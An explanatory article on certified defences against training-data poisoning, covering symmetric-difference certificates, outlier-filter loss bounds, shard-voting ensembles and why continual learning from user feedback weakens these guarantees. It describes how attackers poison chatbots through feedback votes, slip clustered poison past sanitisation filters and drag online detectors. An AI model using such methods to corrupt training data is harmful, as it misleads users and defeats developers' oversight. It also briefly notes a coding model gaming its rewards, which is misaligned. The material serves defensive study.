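# Certified guarantees against training-data poisoning, and whether they hold for models that keep learning

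## What a poisoning certificate promises, and what continual updating changes

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. A developer collects this data, such as labelled photographs or answers that users have rated, and feeds it to a learner, the procedure that turns a dataset into a model. An attacker who inserts, deletes or alters some of the data can make the model behave as the attacker wants. A poisoning certificate is a proof that a stated property of the model will still hold if the attacker changes no more than a stated amount of the data, whatever the changes are. Nearly all such proofs concern models that developers train once, on a fixed dataset.

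When a chatbot provider collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and periodically trains the model towards the answers people liked, an ordinary user can poison the model by voting. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who could only write prompts and vote. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, then upvoted that statement when it appeared. After training on 2,000 items of feedback, a tenth of them malicious, a small open model chose a false claim about an invented animal in as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with fake financial news, 100 malicious items among 10,000 honest ones still raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%.

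The effect was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Insecure coding habits carried over to 60% of solutions, but for the invented animal and the fake news the model mostly kept its old answers, and 5,000 malicious items out of 10,000 moved it only to 16%. These results fall short of showing that one person can change how a commercial chatbot behaves. But the absolute number of poisoned items mattered more than their share, so even a large crowd may not drown out one bad actor.

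### The definition

Write $D$ for the training set at hand, $x$ for an input, and $f(D,x)$ for the answer to $x$ from the model that the learner builds out of $D$. The usual distance between $D$ and some other dataset $D'$ is the size of their symmetric difference, the set of samples that appear in one but not in the other:

$$D \ominus D' = (D \setminus D') \cup (D' \setminus D)$$

This size, as *Run-Off Election* (2023) notes, equals the number of insertions and deletions it takes to turn one set into the other. A certificate of radius $r$ for the input $x$ is then a proof that

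$$f(D',x) = f(D,x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le r.$$

The poison budget is the most the defender assumes an attacker can change, and the certified radius is the largest budget for which the proof holds.

Inserting or deleting a sample adds one element to the symmetric difference between the original and poisoned training sets. Replacing a sample adds two, because the old sample is only in the original set and the new one is only in the poisoned set. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count a changed label as two for the same reason. A radius of 9 therefore covers nine inserted images but only four altered ones.

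Other papers define the attacker's budget differently. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, count each replaced sample once, exclude insertions and deletions, and separately limit how far the attacker may move a sample's features, its label and the test input. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) limits the total size of the perturbations, summed over every image, rather than the number of images changed. Comparing two papers' radii without these definitions can therefore be misleading.

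Retraining on every dataset within the budget would show whether poisoning could change the result, but the number of models quickly becomes impractical. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) calculated that this would take 92 decision trees for 13 training points, of which an attacker may have planted up to two. For 1,000 points and up to ten suspects, it would take about $10^{23}$. These counts cover only the removal of points. Checking insertions is harder because an attacker who adds images can choose from every image that could exist.

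They instead reason about all the datasets together, which in the 13-point example replaces 92 rounds of training with a short calculation. The tree first splits the points at a threshold, and nine of them, seven white and two black, land on the same side as the input being classified, so the tree predicts white. If any two points are removed, the threshold remains a best choice and the white share on that side is between 5/7 and 1, so the prediction is still white.

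Drews and colleagues call their tool sound but incomplete because of this shortcut. Every prediction it reports as robust is robust, but it fails to certify some robust predictions. Many certificates have the same limitation, so the certified radius is a lower bound on the true one, and a prediction with a certified radius of zero may still be safe.

For a whole test set, the standard score is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the given budget. It never rises as the budget grows. It is also pessimistic because, as Levine and Feizi point out, it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned samples, up to the full budget, for each test input. A real attacker poisons the data only once. A collective certificate is meant to reduce this pessimism by bounding how many of a set of predictions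 one attack can change.

### Filters, and defences that nobody has broken yet

The most obvious defence against poisoning is to find the poisoned data and remove it. *UTrace* (2024) classes this as a heuristic defence, which relies on assumptions about what clean data looks like or how the attack works. If those assumptions hold, a filter can work very well, and may well catch an attack far larger than any certified radius. But defenders have to fit the filter, often to the same data the attacker has tampered with. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, found that an attacker with enough poisoned data could subvert the outlier detector.

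A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against new ones. According to *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), traditional defences either fail to generalise to new attacks or do not suit general training. A certificate covers every attack within its budget, including ones that no one has thought of. For example, the symmetric-difference definition covers deletion attacks. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that these attacks remain understudied and that almost all the attack literature uses insertion or substitution.

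A certificate covers only attacks within its budget. If the attacker poisons even one sample more than $r$, the certificate implies neither that the attack will succeed nor that it will fail. It also does not cover what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure instead of, or as well as, the data, because the proof assumes that the learner runs as specified.

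Filters and certificates can be combined. Steinhardt and his co-authors certify a learner that removes outliers before training, though their guarantee is a different kind from the one defined above.

### Average loss, single predictions, and what "certified" leaves out

The 2017 guarantee is an upper bound on the classifier's average test loss. It holds if the training and test distributions are close together and removing outliers does not much change the distribution of the clean data. Because the bound covers only the average, it can hold even when an attack succeeds. For example, an attacker might get one loan application approved while the model still handles nearly all the others correctly.

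In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) contrasts this with the pointwise certificate, which covers one prediction on one input, and argues that the pointwise kind suits decisions like loans and parole. The definition with $f(D,x)$ above is pointwise. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) gives a pointwise certificate for numerical predictions, which proves that no combination of insertions and deletions within the budget can push the number outside a range the user has chosen.

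A pointwise certificate guarantees that the answer would have been the same without the attack, but not that it is right. As Rosenfeld puts it, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of a learner that ignores its training data and answers "negative" to everything. No amount of poison changes its output, so every prediction has an unlimited certified radius, even though the learner is wrong on every positive case. Certified accuracy therefore counts only predictions that are correct as well as certified at the given radius.

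Balcan and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that the predicted label is correct as long as the attacker has corrupted at most a given fraction of the data. This requires assuming that the true rule belongs to a class of rules known in advance, though they later relax this assumption and get a weaker guarantee. The assumption is strong for digits or road signs, and even stronger for open-ended text.

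The defender does not need to start with a clean dataset. The symmetric difference between $D$ and $D'$ is the same in both directions, as the proofs in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) make explicit. If the defender computes a radius of $r$ on a poisoned dataset, and the attacker made at most $r$ changes, then the clean dataset is one of the $D'$ that the proof covers, and the model trained on it would have given the same answer. Methods that let many models vote, and compute the radius from the winner's lead, work directly on poisoned data in this way. The attacker can lower the radius, so that fewer predictions have a useful certificate, but he cannot use $k$ changes to flip an answer and leave it with a radius of $k$ or more.

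Some certificates have a chance of being false. Rosenfeld's general method adds random noise to the training data and takes a majority vote over the results. Nobody can compute that vote exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The certificate then holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is small and shrinks with more samples but never reaches zero. Levine and Feizi get a deterministic certificate, which has no such chance of error, by fixing every random choice in training. Rosenfeld gets one for linear classifiers by replacing the sampling with a formula.

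The distinction matters little for a single prediction but more for a large number of them, because with $\alpha = 0.001$ on each of a million predictions, the expected number of false certificates could be as high as a thousand.

### When the model keeps learning

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and deploys it. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns similarly from which suggestions people accept. Cursor calls this approach unusual and says most other providers train on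 static datasets or paid labels and release a model every few months.

Jackson and colleagues discuss the model gaming its rewards at some length but do not mention malicious users. The tests before each release sensibly look for significant regressions, but the poisoned models of Hillel and colleagues had no general regression to detect, since their scores on a broad knowledge test stayed around 60%.

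A loop like this breaks several assumptions in the definition of a certificate. Most obviously, $D$ is no longer fixed. An attacker who gets five samples into each update uses up a radius of 50 after ten updates, which take a little over two days at Composer's fastest pace. Counting samples also makes the defence look stronger than it is. Steinhardt et al. observed in 2017 that an attacker can inject data "simply by creating a user account", and one account can cast hundreds of votes, so a single determined person may be able to exceed a budget of 50 samples.

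Then there is the matter of what the new weights start from. The certificate treats the answer as a function of a set of samples, and Levine and Feizi go to some trouble to make that true, sorting the data before training and fixing the random seeds. A continually updated model starts instead from its previous weights. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write the update as

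$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, z_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the current weights and $z_t$ for the next data point. Take the simplest case, a running average with $\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\theta_t + \eta z_t$. A poisoned point enters with weight $\eta$, and after $s$ further steps it still has weight $\eta(1-\eta)^s$. With $\eta = 0.01$, about 37% of its influence is left after a hundred clean steps, and deleting the point from the database does nothing about that. Neural networks have no such tidy decay formula. Fendley and colleagues use the word persistence for how well a poison survives later training on clean data, and they treat it as one of the standard measures of an attack.

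When a model keeps learning, an adaptive attacker can also observe it between updates and choose the next batch of poisoned data accordingly, whereas a static attacker fixes all the poisoned data before training starts. For a single training run on a finished dataset, the difference hardly matters to a pointwise certificate, which covers every choice of samples within the budget, but it matters a great deal over a sequence of updates. Bose and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which adaptive poisoners did more damage than static ones, and they report that, to the best of their knowledge, all previous certificates assumed a static attacker.

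A subtler problem, and possibly the worst, is that poison can also change the honest data. A certificate compares the actual training data with the data the developer would have had without the attack, on the assumption that the honest contributions are identical in both. But honest users of a deployed model rate that model's own answers, so if earlier poison has changed the answers, it has changed the honest ratings too. Two datasets that began a handful of samples apart can then drift much further apart with no further action by the attacker. Composer is in this situation because Cursor deliberately trains it on data from the current version, for good engineering reasons.

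How much a given certificate is worth to a model that keeps learning comes down to four questions:

1. What does the budget count? It might be samples, replacements, users, stretches of time or a fraction of the data, and an attacker who is cheap in one unit can be expensive in another.
2. Over what period? A budget per update and a budget for the model's whole history are very different promises when the weights carry over.
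3. May the attacker adapt, choosing new poison after seeing what the last batch did?
4. What must the developer store or retrain at each update to keep the proof valid? Retraining everything from scratch restores most of the assumptions, if anyone can afford to do it every five hours.

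## Bounding the loss of a classifier that removes outliers first

A pointwise certificate protects one prediction at a time. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang instead study how high poisoning can push a classifier's average loss when its developer removes suspicious data and trains on the rest. For a given dataset, their method computes an approximate upper bound on that loss and an attack that often comes close to it.

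Poisoning is modelled as a game that starts with $n$ clean training points, $D_c$. The attacker sees all of them and knows exactly how the defender will filter and train. He adds $\epsilon n$ points of his own, $D_p$, but cannot edit or delete the clean ones. With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and 25,000 film reviews, for example, he can add 750. The defender picks a feasible set $F$, meaning all labelled points that would count as plausible, discards the training points outside it, and fits a model to the rest.

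The models are linear classifiers. Each one is a list of weights $\theta$, one per feature, and it labels an input $x$ as $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of the weighted sum $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. Training minimises the hinge loss,

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\;1-y\langle\theta,x\rangle),$$

which is zero for a point well on the right side of the boundary and at least 1 for a point on the wrong side. An average hinge loss of 0.07 on test data thus means that the classifier gets at most 7% of it wrong. The loss also grows without limit as a point moves further to the wrong side, which is why the defender needs $F$. Without a filter, a single absurd training point can in some cases move the weights as far as the attacker likes.

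### Swapping the order of play

The defender wants to know the worst test loss over every possible $D_p$. Computing it directly is intractable in general, because the attacker tries to raise the loss on clean test data but can affect it only through the weights, which the defender chooses to minimise the loss on the poisoned training data.

Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with a quantity that is easier to handle. Write $L(\theta;S)$ for the sum of the losses over a set $S$, and $\hat\theta$ for the weights that the defender ends up with. Then

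$$\text{test loss of }\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac1n L(\hat\theta;D_c)\;\le\;\frac1n L\big(\hat\theta;\,D_c\cup(D_p\cap F)\big).$$

The approximation assumes that the average loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data. The inequality needs no assumption, because losses are never negative and the poisoned points that survive the filter can only add to the sum. A further approximation lets the defender keep all the clean points, including those that $F$ would have discarded. The defender now minimises exactly what the attacker maximises, and the worst case becomes what the authors call the minimax loss:

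$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_\theta\;\frac1n L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p).$$

Here the attacker moves first, and the defender answers with the best weights for that particular poison. If the defender had to move first, the attacker could look at the weights before choosing his points, which can only help him. Reversing the order therefore gives an upper bound:

$$M\;\le\;\min_\theta U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\frac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

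So the bound is the clean loss plus the poison fraction times the largest loss of any point in $F$. Once the weights are fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss to the total independently of the others, so the attacker does best by placing all $\epsilon n$ of them at the highest-loss point that the filter lets through. This means we only need to search for that one point, rather than over sets of thousands of points.

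$U(\theta)$ is at least $M$ for every choice of weights. Suppose some weights have a clean loss of 0.03, and the worst point in $F$ has a loss of 0.2 under them. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the bound is $0.03+0.3\times0.2=0.09$. Better weights might lower it, but a defender who stops searching early still has a valid bound on $M$.

### How one algorithm finds both the bound and an attack

The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and runs for $\epsilon n$ rounds. In each round it finds the point in $F$ with the highest loss under the current weights, computes $U$, adds the point to a list, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers $U$. The smallest $U$ from any round, written $U^*$, is the upper bound. The list is a candidate attack of exactly the permitted size.

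Training on the clean data plus this list gives weights $\tilde\theta$, and their loss cannot exceed $M$, because $M$ is the maximum over all such lists. The true value of $M$ therefore lies between two numbers that the defender can compute:

$$\frac1n L(\tilde\theta;D_c\cup D_p)\;\le\;M\;\le\;U^*.$$

The gap between the two numbers is at most the algorithm's average regret. Regret is the algorithm's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single choice of weights in hindsight. With a suitable step size, average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the two numbers are close on a large dataset. This proof needs the loss to be convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, which rules out neural networks. The attacker could steer a non-convex learner into a bad local minimum, which would invalidate the upper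 bound.

The method comes from online learning, the study of learners that update after each new example, but here the rounds are only a way to compute the bound. Each round uses the whole clean dataset and one new poisoned point generated by the algorithm, and nobody deploys the intermediate weights. The defender in the game trains only once, on a finished dataset, until the training loss reaches its minimum.

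### Spheres, slabs and an oracle

The bound is only as good as $F$. Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters built on class centroids, where $\mu_y$ is the average of all points with label $y$ and $\mu_{-y}$ is the average of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point if it lies within a radius $r_y$ of its own centroid:

$$\|x-\mu_y\|_2\le r_y.$$

The slab filter looks only along the line that joins the two centroids, and keeps a point if it is not too far from its own centroid in that direction:

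$$|\langle x-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y.$$

A point can be abnormal in a thousand irrelevant features and still pass the slab filter, so the two filters work best together. For a linear classifier, finding the worst point that passes both requires solving one small optimisation problem per label.

A fixed filter does not depend on the poisoned data. One example is a rule that accepts only documents made up of approved words. Another is an oracle that knows the true centroids. No real defender knows them, but if an attacker can beat even the oracle, defenders have reason to worry. A data-dependent filter estimates the centroids from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, which makes it practical but also lets the attacker tamper with it.

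The oracle defense worked well on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network. Even with 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, and none of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%.

Film reviews were much easier to attack. On the IMDB dataset, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to get past the oracle. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them useless for judging sentiment. The useless features enlarge $F$ without moving the two classes further apart, which gives the attacker more points to choose from. The upper bound was also loose here, partly because it lets the attacker use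 fractional word counts.

### What the approximations leave out

The first approximation, that training loss is close to test loss, fails if the model overfits. Steinhardt and colleagues control overfitting with regularisation, which limits the size of the weights. The two losses can then differ by at most an amount roughly proportional to that limit divided by $\sqrt n$. The approximation also requires the test data to come from the same distribution as the clean training data.

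The other approximation assumes that discarding honest outliers does little harm, which depends on how strict the filter is. The paper's example threshold removes 30% of the data. That may be harmless for handwritten digits, but if the discarded points include rare honest cases, the real classifier's loss could exceed $M$.

The more important limit for a deployed system is that the algorithm needs the clean dataset as input, and a developer who has collected data from the public does not know which part of it is clean. The paper therefore presents the bound as a tool for testing a defence at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and says that it does not guarantee the performance of a deployed model. Certificates based on votes can be computed without knowing which data is clean.

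The inequality is also loose because $M$ includes the loss on the poisoned points, which the defender does not care about. It therefore overstates the damage whenever the model fails to fit the poison. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, avoid this by maximising the clean training loss itself. Their defender uses logistic regression, a close relative of the classifier above, with no filter. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and features between 0 and 1. They reformulate the problem so that a general-purpose solver can search for attacks while keeping an upper bound on the loss any attack could cause. On eight datasets, the reformulation gave much tighter upper bounds than a direct formulation within the same time limit, but proving that an attack was the worst possible remained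 difficult.

Newer certificates still commonly bound average loss. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does so by following the training run, while *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also considers the number of misclassified test points, for which hinge loss is only a stand-in.

### Poisoning the filter, and getting past it

When Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the oracle's centroids with ones estimated from the poisoned data, test error at 30% poison rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. On MNIST-1-7, the attack put almost all its points in one place, which pulled a centroid towards them and rotated the line between the two centroids. The slab rotated with the line, so it now contained points that the original filter would have rejected.

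At 5% poison or less, the centroids move much less, and the computed ceiling on the average training loss for MNIST-1-7 was still only 0.12. This figure is a weaker guarantee than the oracle bounds because part of the calculation is a random search over how the attacker divides the poison among up to four locations, which can miss the worst division.

A year later, the same three researchers tested five filters against attacks limited to 3% poison in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They fitted each filter to the clean and poisoned data together and set it to discard 5% of each class. Two of the filters were the sphere and the slab. The other three removed, respectively, points that were far from their nearest neighbours, points that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, and points that lay far from the main directions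 of variation in the data.

The attacks got past all five defenses. With poisoned data equal to 3% of the training set, they raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron dataset of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. For Enron, that amounts to about 124 poisoned emails. The fastest attack took 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach an error of 17%.

Part of the method is to place the poisoned points close together. A fake email surrounded by other fakes has close neighbours, and a model trained on all of them tends to fit them, so neither the neighbour filter nor the loss filter is likely to remove it. Bunching the points barely weakens the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that if $F$ is fixed and convex, an attacker can reach the same weights with copies of just two poisoned points, one from each class, as with many different ones. The proof allows fractional copies,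 so, as Costa and colleagues point out, it does not carry over exactly to a fixed whole number of points.

Bunching does not get points past the sphere and slab filters, because 3% of the data can hardly move a centroid. Against these filters, the attacker looks for harmful points inside $F$. In the faster attacks, the attacker first chooses decoy weights that do badly on test data but fit the clean training data fairly well, then searches for points that pull the training towards those weights. The candidate attack from 2017 lacked this step and often picked points that the model would never fit. The loss filter removed them, and the error on Enron reached only 10%. With decoy weights, it reached 23.7%.

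The 2017 bound relies on regularisation to keep training and test loss close, but Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more damaging against the sphere filter. A heavily regularised model has trouble fitting the poisoned and clean data at the same time, so it fits the clean data worse.

The attacks worked because the filters wrongly assumed that harmful data looks unusual. They could work even if both approximations behind the 2017 bound held. The bound had never certified Enron or IMDB as safe, and both datasets proved easy to attack. It had certified MNIST-1-7 for small amounts of poison, and the new attack tried on that dataset had no appreciable effect. Dogfish was in between, with its error rising from 1% to 8%.

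The certificate covers only the sphere and slab filters, at the thresholds used to compute it. A looser filter has a larger $F$ and needs a new calculation. The other three filters have no such bound, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether one could be found for the loss filter.

### Keeping the filter honest over many updates

A budget stated as a fraction has one advantage for a model that keeps learning. If the attacker supplies at most 3% of every batch, he supplies at most 3% of all the data so far. If the developer pools all the data and retrains from scratch after each batch, this budget never runs out, whereas a budget of 50 samples would. Watching the model and adapting doesn't help the attacker either, because $M$ already covers every poisoned set of that size inside $F$.

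This argument holds only if the clean data does not change in response to the poison and training reaches the exact minimum each time. An update that takes a few more steps from the old weights is a different learning algorithm, so it requires a different proof, such as the loss bounds that Bose and colleagues derive for adaptive attackers. The developer would also have to recompute the bound on clean data as the pool grows.

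Above all, the attacker must not be able to influence $F$, so the developer needs centroids or some other reference from a trusted source. Koh and colleagues caution that trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of it could train on that alone. Whether a small amount is enough is an open question, and an attacker who gets poisoned data past the people curating it has compromised the whole defence.

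A trusted reference can still be very useful when the model learns from a stream. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied a classifier that updates after every example, with a filter built from a clean initial dataset that the attacker cannot alter. If the sphere filter is wide enough to include the all-zero input, a simple attack can steer the model very close to any target weights, and each tenfold gain in precision requires only a constant number of extra points. If the filter excludes every point that would push the model towards the target, no number of poisoned examples will get it there. The slab filter did well enough that they think it may be highly effective overall, but their guarantee covers only one set of target weights at a time and does not limit the average loss.

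A fixed reference also goes out of date. Spammers change their vocabulary and so do honest correspondents, so sooner or later the developer will want to refit the centroids to recent data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can then drag them. Their detector accepts any point within a radius $r$ of a single centre and updates the centre after each one. The attacker's best move is to place each new point right on the edge of the sphere, in the direction he wants to go. If the detector started with $n$ points and keeps everything, then after $i$ attack points the centre has moved by at most

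$$\ln\left(1+\frac in\right)$$

radii, because every new point counts for less than the one before. If it keeps only a fixed number of points $n$, replacing its current average with each new arrival, the centre moves by $i/n$ radii, and nothing slows the attacker down. With $n=1{,}000$, dragging the centre three radii takes 3,000 points in the second case and about 19,000 in the first. The detector that forgets can follow honest changes in the data, and this is also what makes it so easy to drag.

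These figures assume that the attacker sends all the new data. If he controls only a fraction $\nu$ of it, honest points keep pulling the centre back, and the average shift given by Kloft and Laskov's formula levels off at $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii. For an attacker with 3% of the traffic, the average shift stays below about 0.03 radii, however long he continues. The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point and that honest data stays centred where it was before the attack. The second assumption may not hold when the data comes from users who rate a poisoned model's answers.

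## Voting over models trained on disjoint shards

The loss bound of Steinhardt and colleagues requires a clean dataset as input. A developer whose only dataset may be poisoned can split it into parts, train a separate model on each part and have the models vote. If each poisoned sample reaches only one model, an attacker with a few samples controls only a few votes.

Levine and Feizi built a certificate called Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) on this idea. The developer chooses a number of shards, $k$, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that computes a number from a sample. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, and the remainder after division by $k$ gives the shard. The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If it used the sample's position in the dataset, for instance, inserting one image could move thousands of others to new shards.

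The developer then trains one base model on each shard, and the ensemble outputs the class that gets the most votes. Ties go to the lower-numbered class. Training has to be deterministic, so that the same shard always produces the same model.

### Why half the lead is safe

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for a rival class $c'$. Suppose the attacker makes $r$ insertions or deletions. Each one changes a single shard, so at least $k-r$ shards are unchanged. The models trained on them are identical to the old ones and vote the same way.

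That leaves at most $r$ models that can vote differently. The worst they can do is to switch from $c$ to $c'$, which takes $r$ votes from the winner and gives $r$ to the rival. The winner still wins if

$$n_c-r\;\ge\;n_{c'}+r+\mathbb 1[c'<c],$$

where the last term is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Solving for $r$ and checking every rival gives the certified radius:

$$r(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

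Apart from the tie rule, this is half the vote margin, rounded down.

If models trained on 50 shards cast 31 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other classes, the margin is 19 and the radius is 9, however ties are broken. Nine poisoned images could at worst make the count 22 to 21, so "cat" would still win, but a tenth could make it 21 to 22. The radius covers only four replacements, since replacing one image can change two shards.

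The proof doesn't depend on what kind of model votes, so it works for neural networks, whose training nobody can analyse exactly. An attacker who knows the hash function could choose an image's shard by slightly brightening one pixel, but the guarantee would still hold because the proof already covers the worst case, in which every poisoned image lands in a different shard.

### The price in accuracy

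The radius cannot exceed $k/2$, even when all the models agree. More shards raise this ceiling but leave each base model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The median radius here is the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard (average) | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
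|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting works well on MNIST. Models trained on only 20 digits each are wrong half the time, but they make different mistakes, and a vote among 3,000 of them is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from a few examples. With 1,000 shards, the ensemble classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly even without an attack, so it has no median radius. With 50 shards, the median radius is nine, or 0.018% of the training set.

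Training takes little compute because each image goes into only one model. The 1,200 MNIST models take about 20 seconds each on one GPU, or under seven hours in total, and they can train in parallel. Classifying a new input takes more compute than it would with a single model, because every model has to process it.

### Changing how the votes count

The DPA certificate assumes that every poisoned sample turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. Poisoning a shard does less damage if its model wasn't already voting for the winner, but an attacker with a small budget will avoid those shards. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* lets each sample reach several models, which leaves fewer shards where a poisoned sample does the full damage.

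Finite Aggregation splits the data into $kd$ small parts instead of $k$ shards and copies each part into the training sets of $d$ different models. There are $kd$ models, and each still sees about $1/k$ of the data, so its accuracy hardly changes. A poisoned sample now reaches $d$ models, but each has only one vote among $kd$. Let $a$ be the share of those $d$ models that vote for the winner, and $b$ the share that vote for the runner-up. In the worst case, the sample cuts the winner's lead by

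$$\frac{1+a-b}{k}$$

as a fraction of all votes. Under DPA the certificate always charges $2/k$. Suppose $d=4$, and the four models that share a sample cast two votes for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for another class. Then the charge is only $1.25/k$. To certify a budget of $r$, the developer adds up the $r$ largest charges and checks that the total doesn't use up the lead over any rival.

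Starting from 50 shards, setting $d=32$ raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten insertions or deletions from 46.4% to 50.3%. On MNIST, starting from 1,200 shards, it raised the share certified against 300 insertions or deletions from 77.1% to 80.2%. The largest gain on traffic signs was 4.8 percentage points. These gains are useful but require 32 times as many models, or 1,600 for CIFAR-10 and 38,400 for MNIST.

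*Run-Off Election* uses more of the output of models that the developer has already trained. Each base model scores every class, but an ordinary vote counts only the class with the highest score. In a run-off, the models first vote as usual to select the two leading classes. Each model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so models that first voted for another class also help decide the result.

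In the cat and dog example, seven models voted for other classes. If five of them score "cat" above "dog", the second count is 36 to 14, and an attacker needs at least eleven poisoned samples to bring "dog" level, compared with ten to make it win the first count. If all seven prefer "dog", the second count is 31 to 19, and seven samples are enough to overturn it. The run-off can therefore raise or lower the number of poisoned samples needed for a given input, depending on the models' second preferences. A certificate for the run-off must also cover attacks that bring in a different rival or keep the leader out.

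### How much any defence could tolerate

These refinements change the results by a few points. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate for a given test input. It conjectures that if even the most data-efficient learner possible needs at least $n$ clean samples to get that input right, then no defence trained on $N$ samples can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones and still be accurate.

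An example with a rare bird shows why this is plausible. If one photograph in a thousand shows the bird, a learner needs about a thousand photographs to see it once, and a dataset of 50,000 contains about 50 pictures of it. An attacker who adds 50 more under the wrong name leaves about as many wrong labels as right ones, and no training procedure can determine which are correct.

If the conjecture is true, voting over shards is close to the best possible defence. A developer can make $N/n$ shards of $n$ samples each, the base models will mostly be right, and the vote can stay correct even if a sizeable share of the shards are poisoned. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that the conjecture has been proved for two idealised learning problems, but caution that $n$ is usually unknown and that the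 constant factors the conjecture leaves out can make a big difference in practice.

The conjecture also suggests that the way to tolerate more poison is to find base models that learn from less data. Levine and Feizi give an example for an attacker who can change only labels. Because the images are then trustworthy, all the base models can share a feature extractor, a network that learns to describe images without using labels, and each model needs labels only for its own shard. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, this raises a single base model's accuracy from 23% to 76% and the vote's from 45% to 89%. The prediction for the median test image then withstands 392 changed labels.

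### One attack on many predictions

Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could poison the data separately for each test input, although he can poison it only once. Suppose five models vote on three yes-or-no questions, and each answer wins by three votes to two. Models 1, 2 and 3 cast the winning votes on the first question, models 1, 4 and 5 on the second, and models 2, 4 and 5 on the third. One poisoned sample affects only one model, but that is enough to flip any one of the answers, so none has a pointwise certificate. Since no model is on the winning side of all three, at least one answer stays the same.

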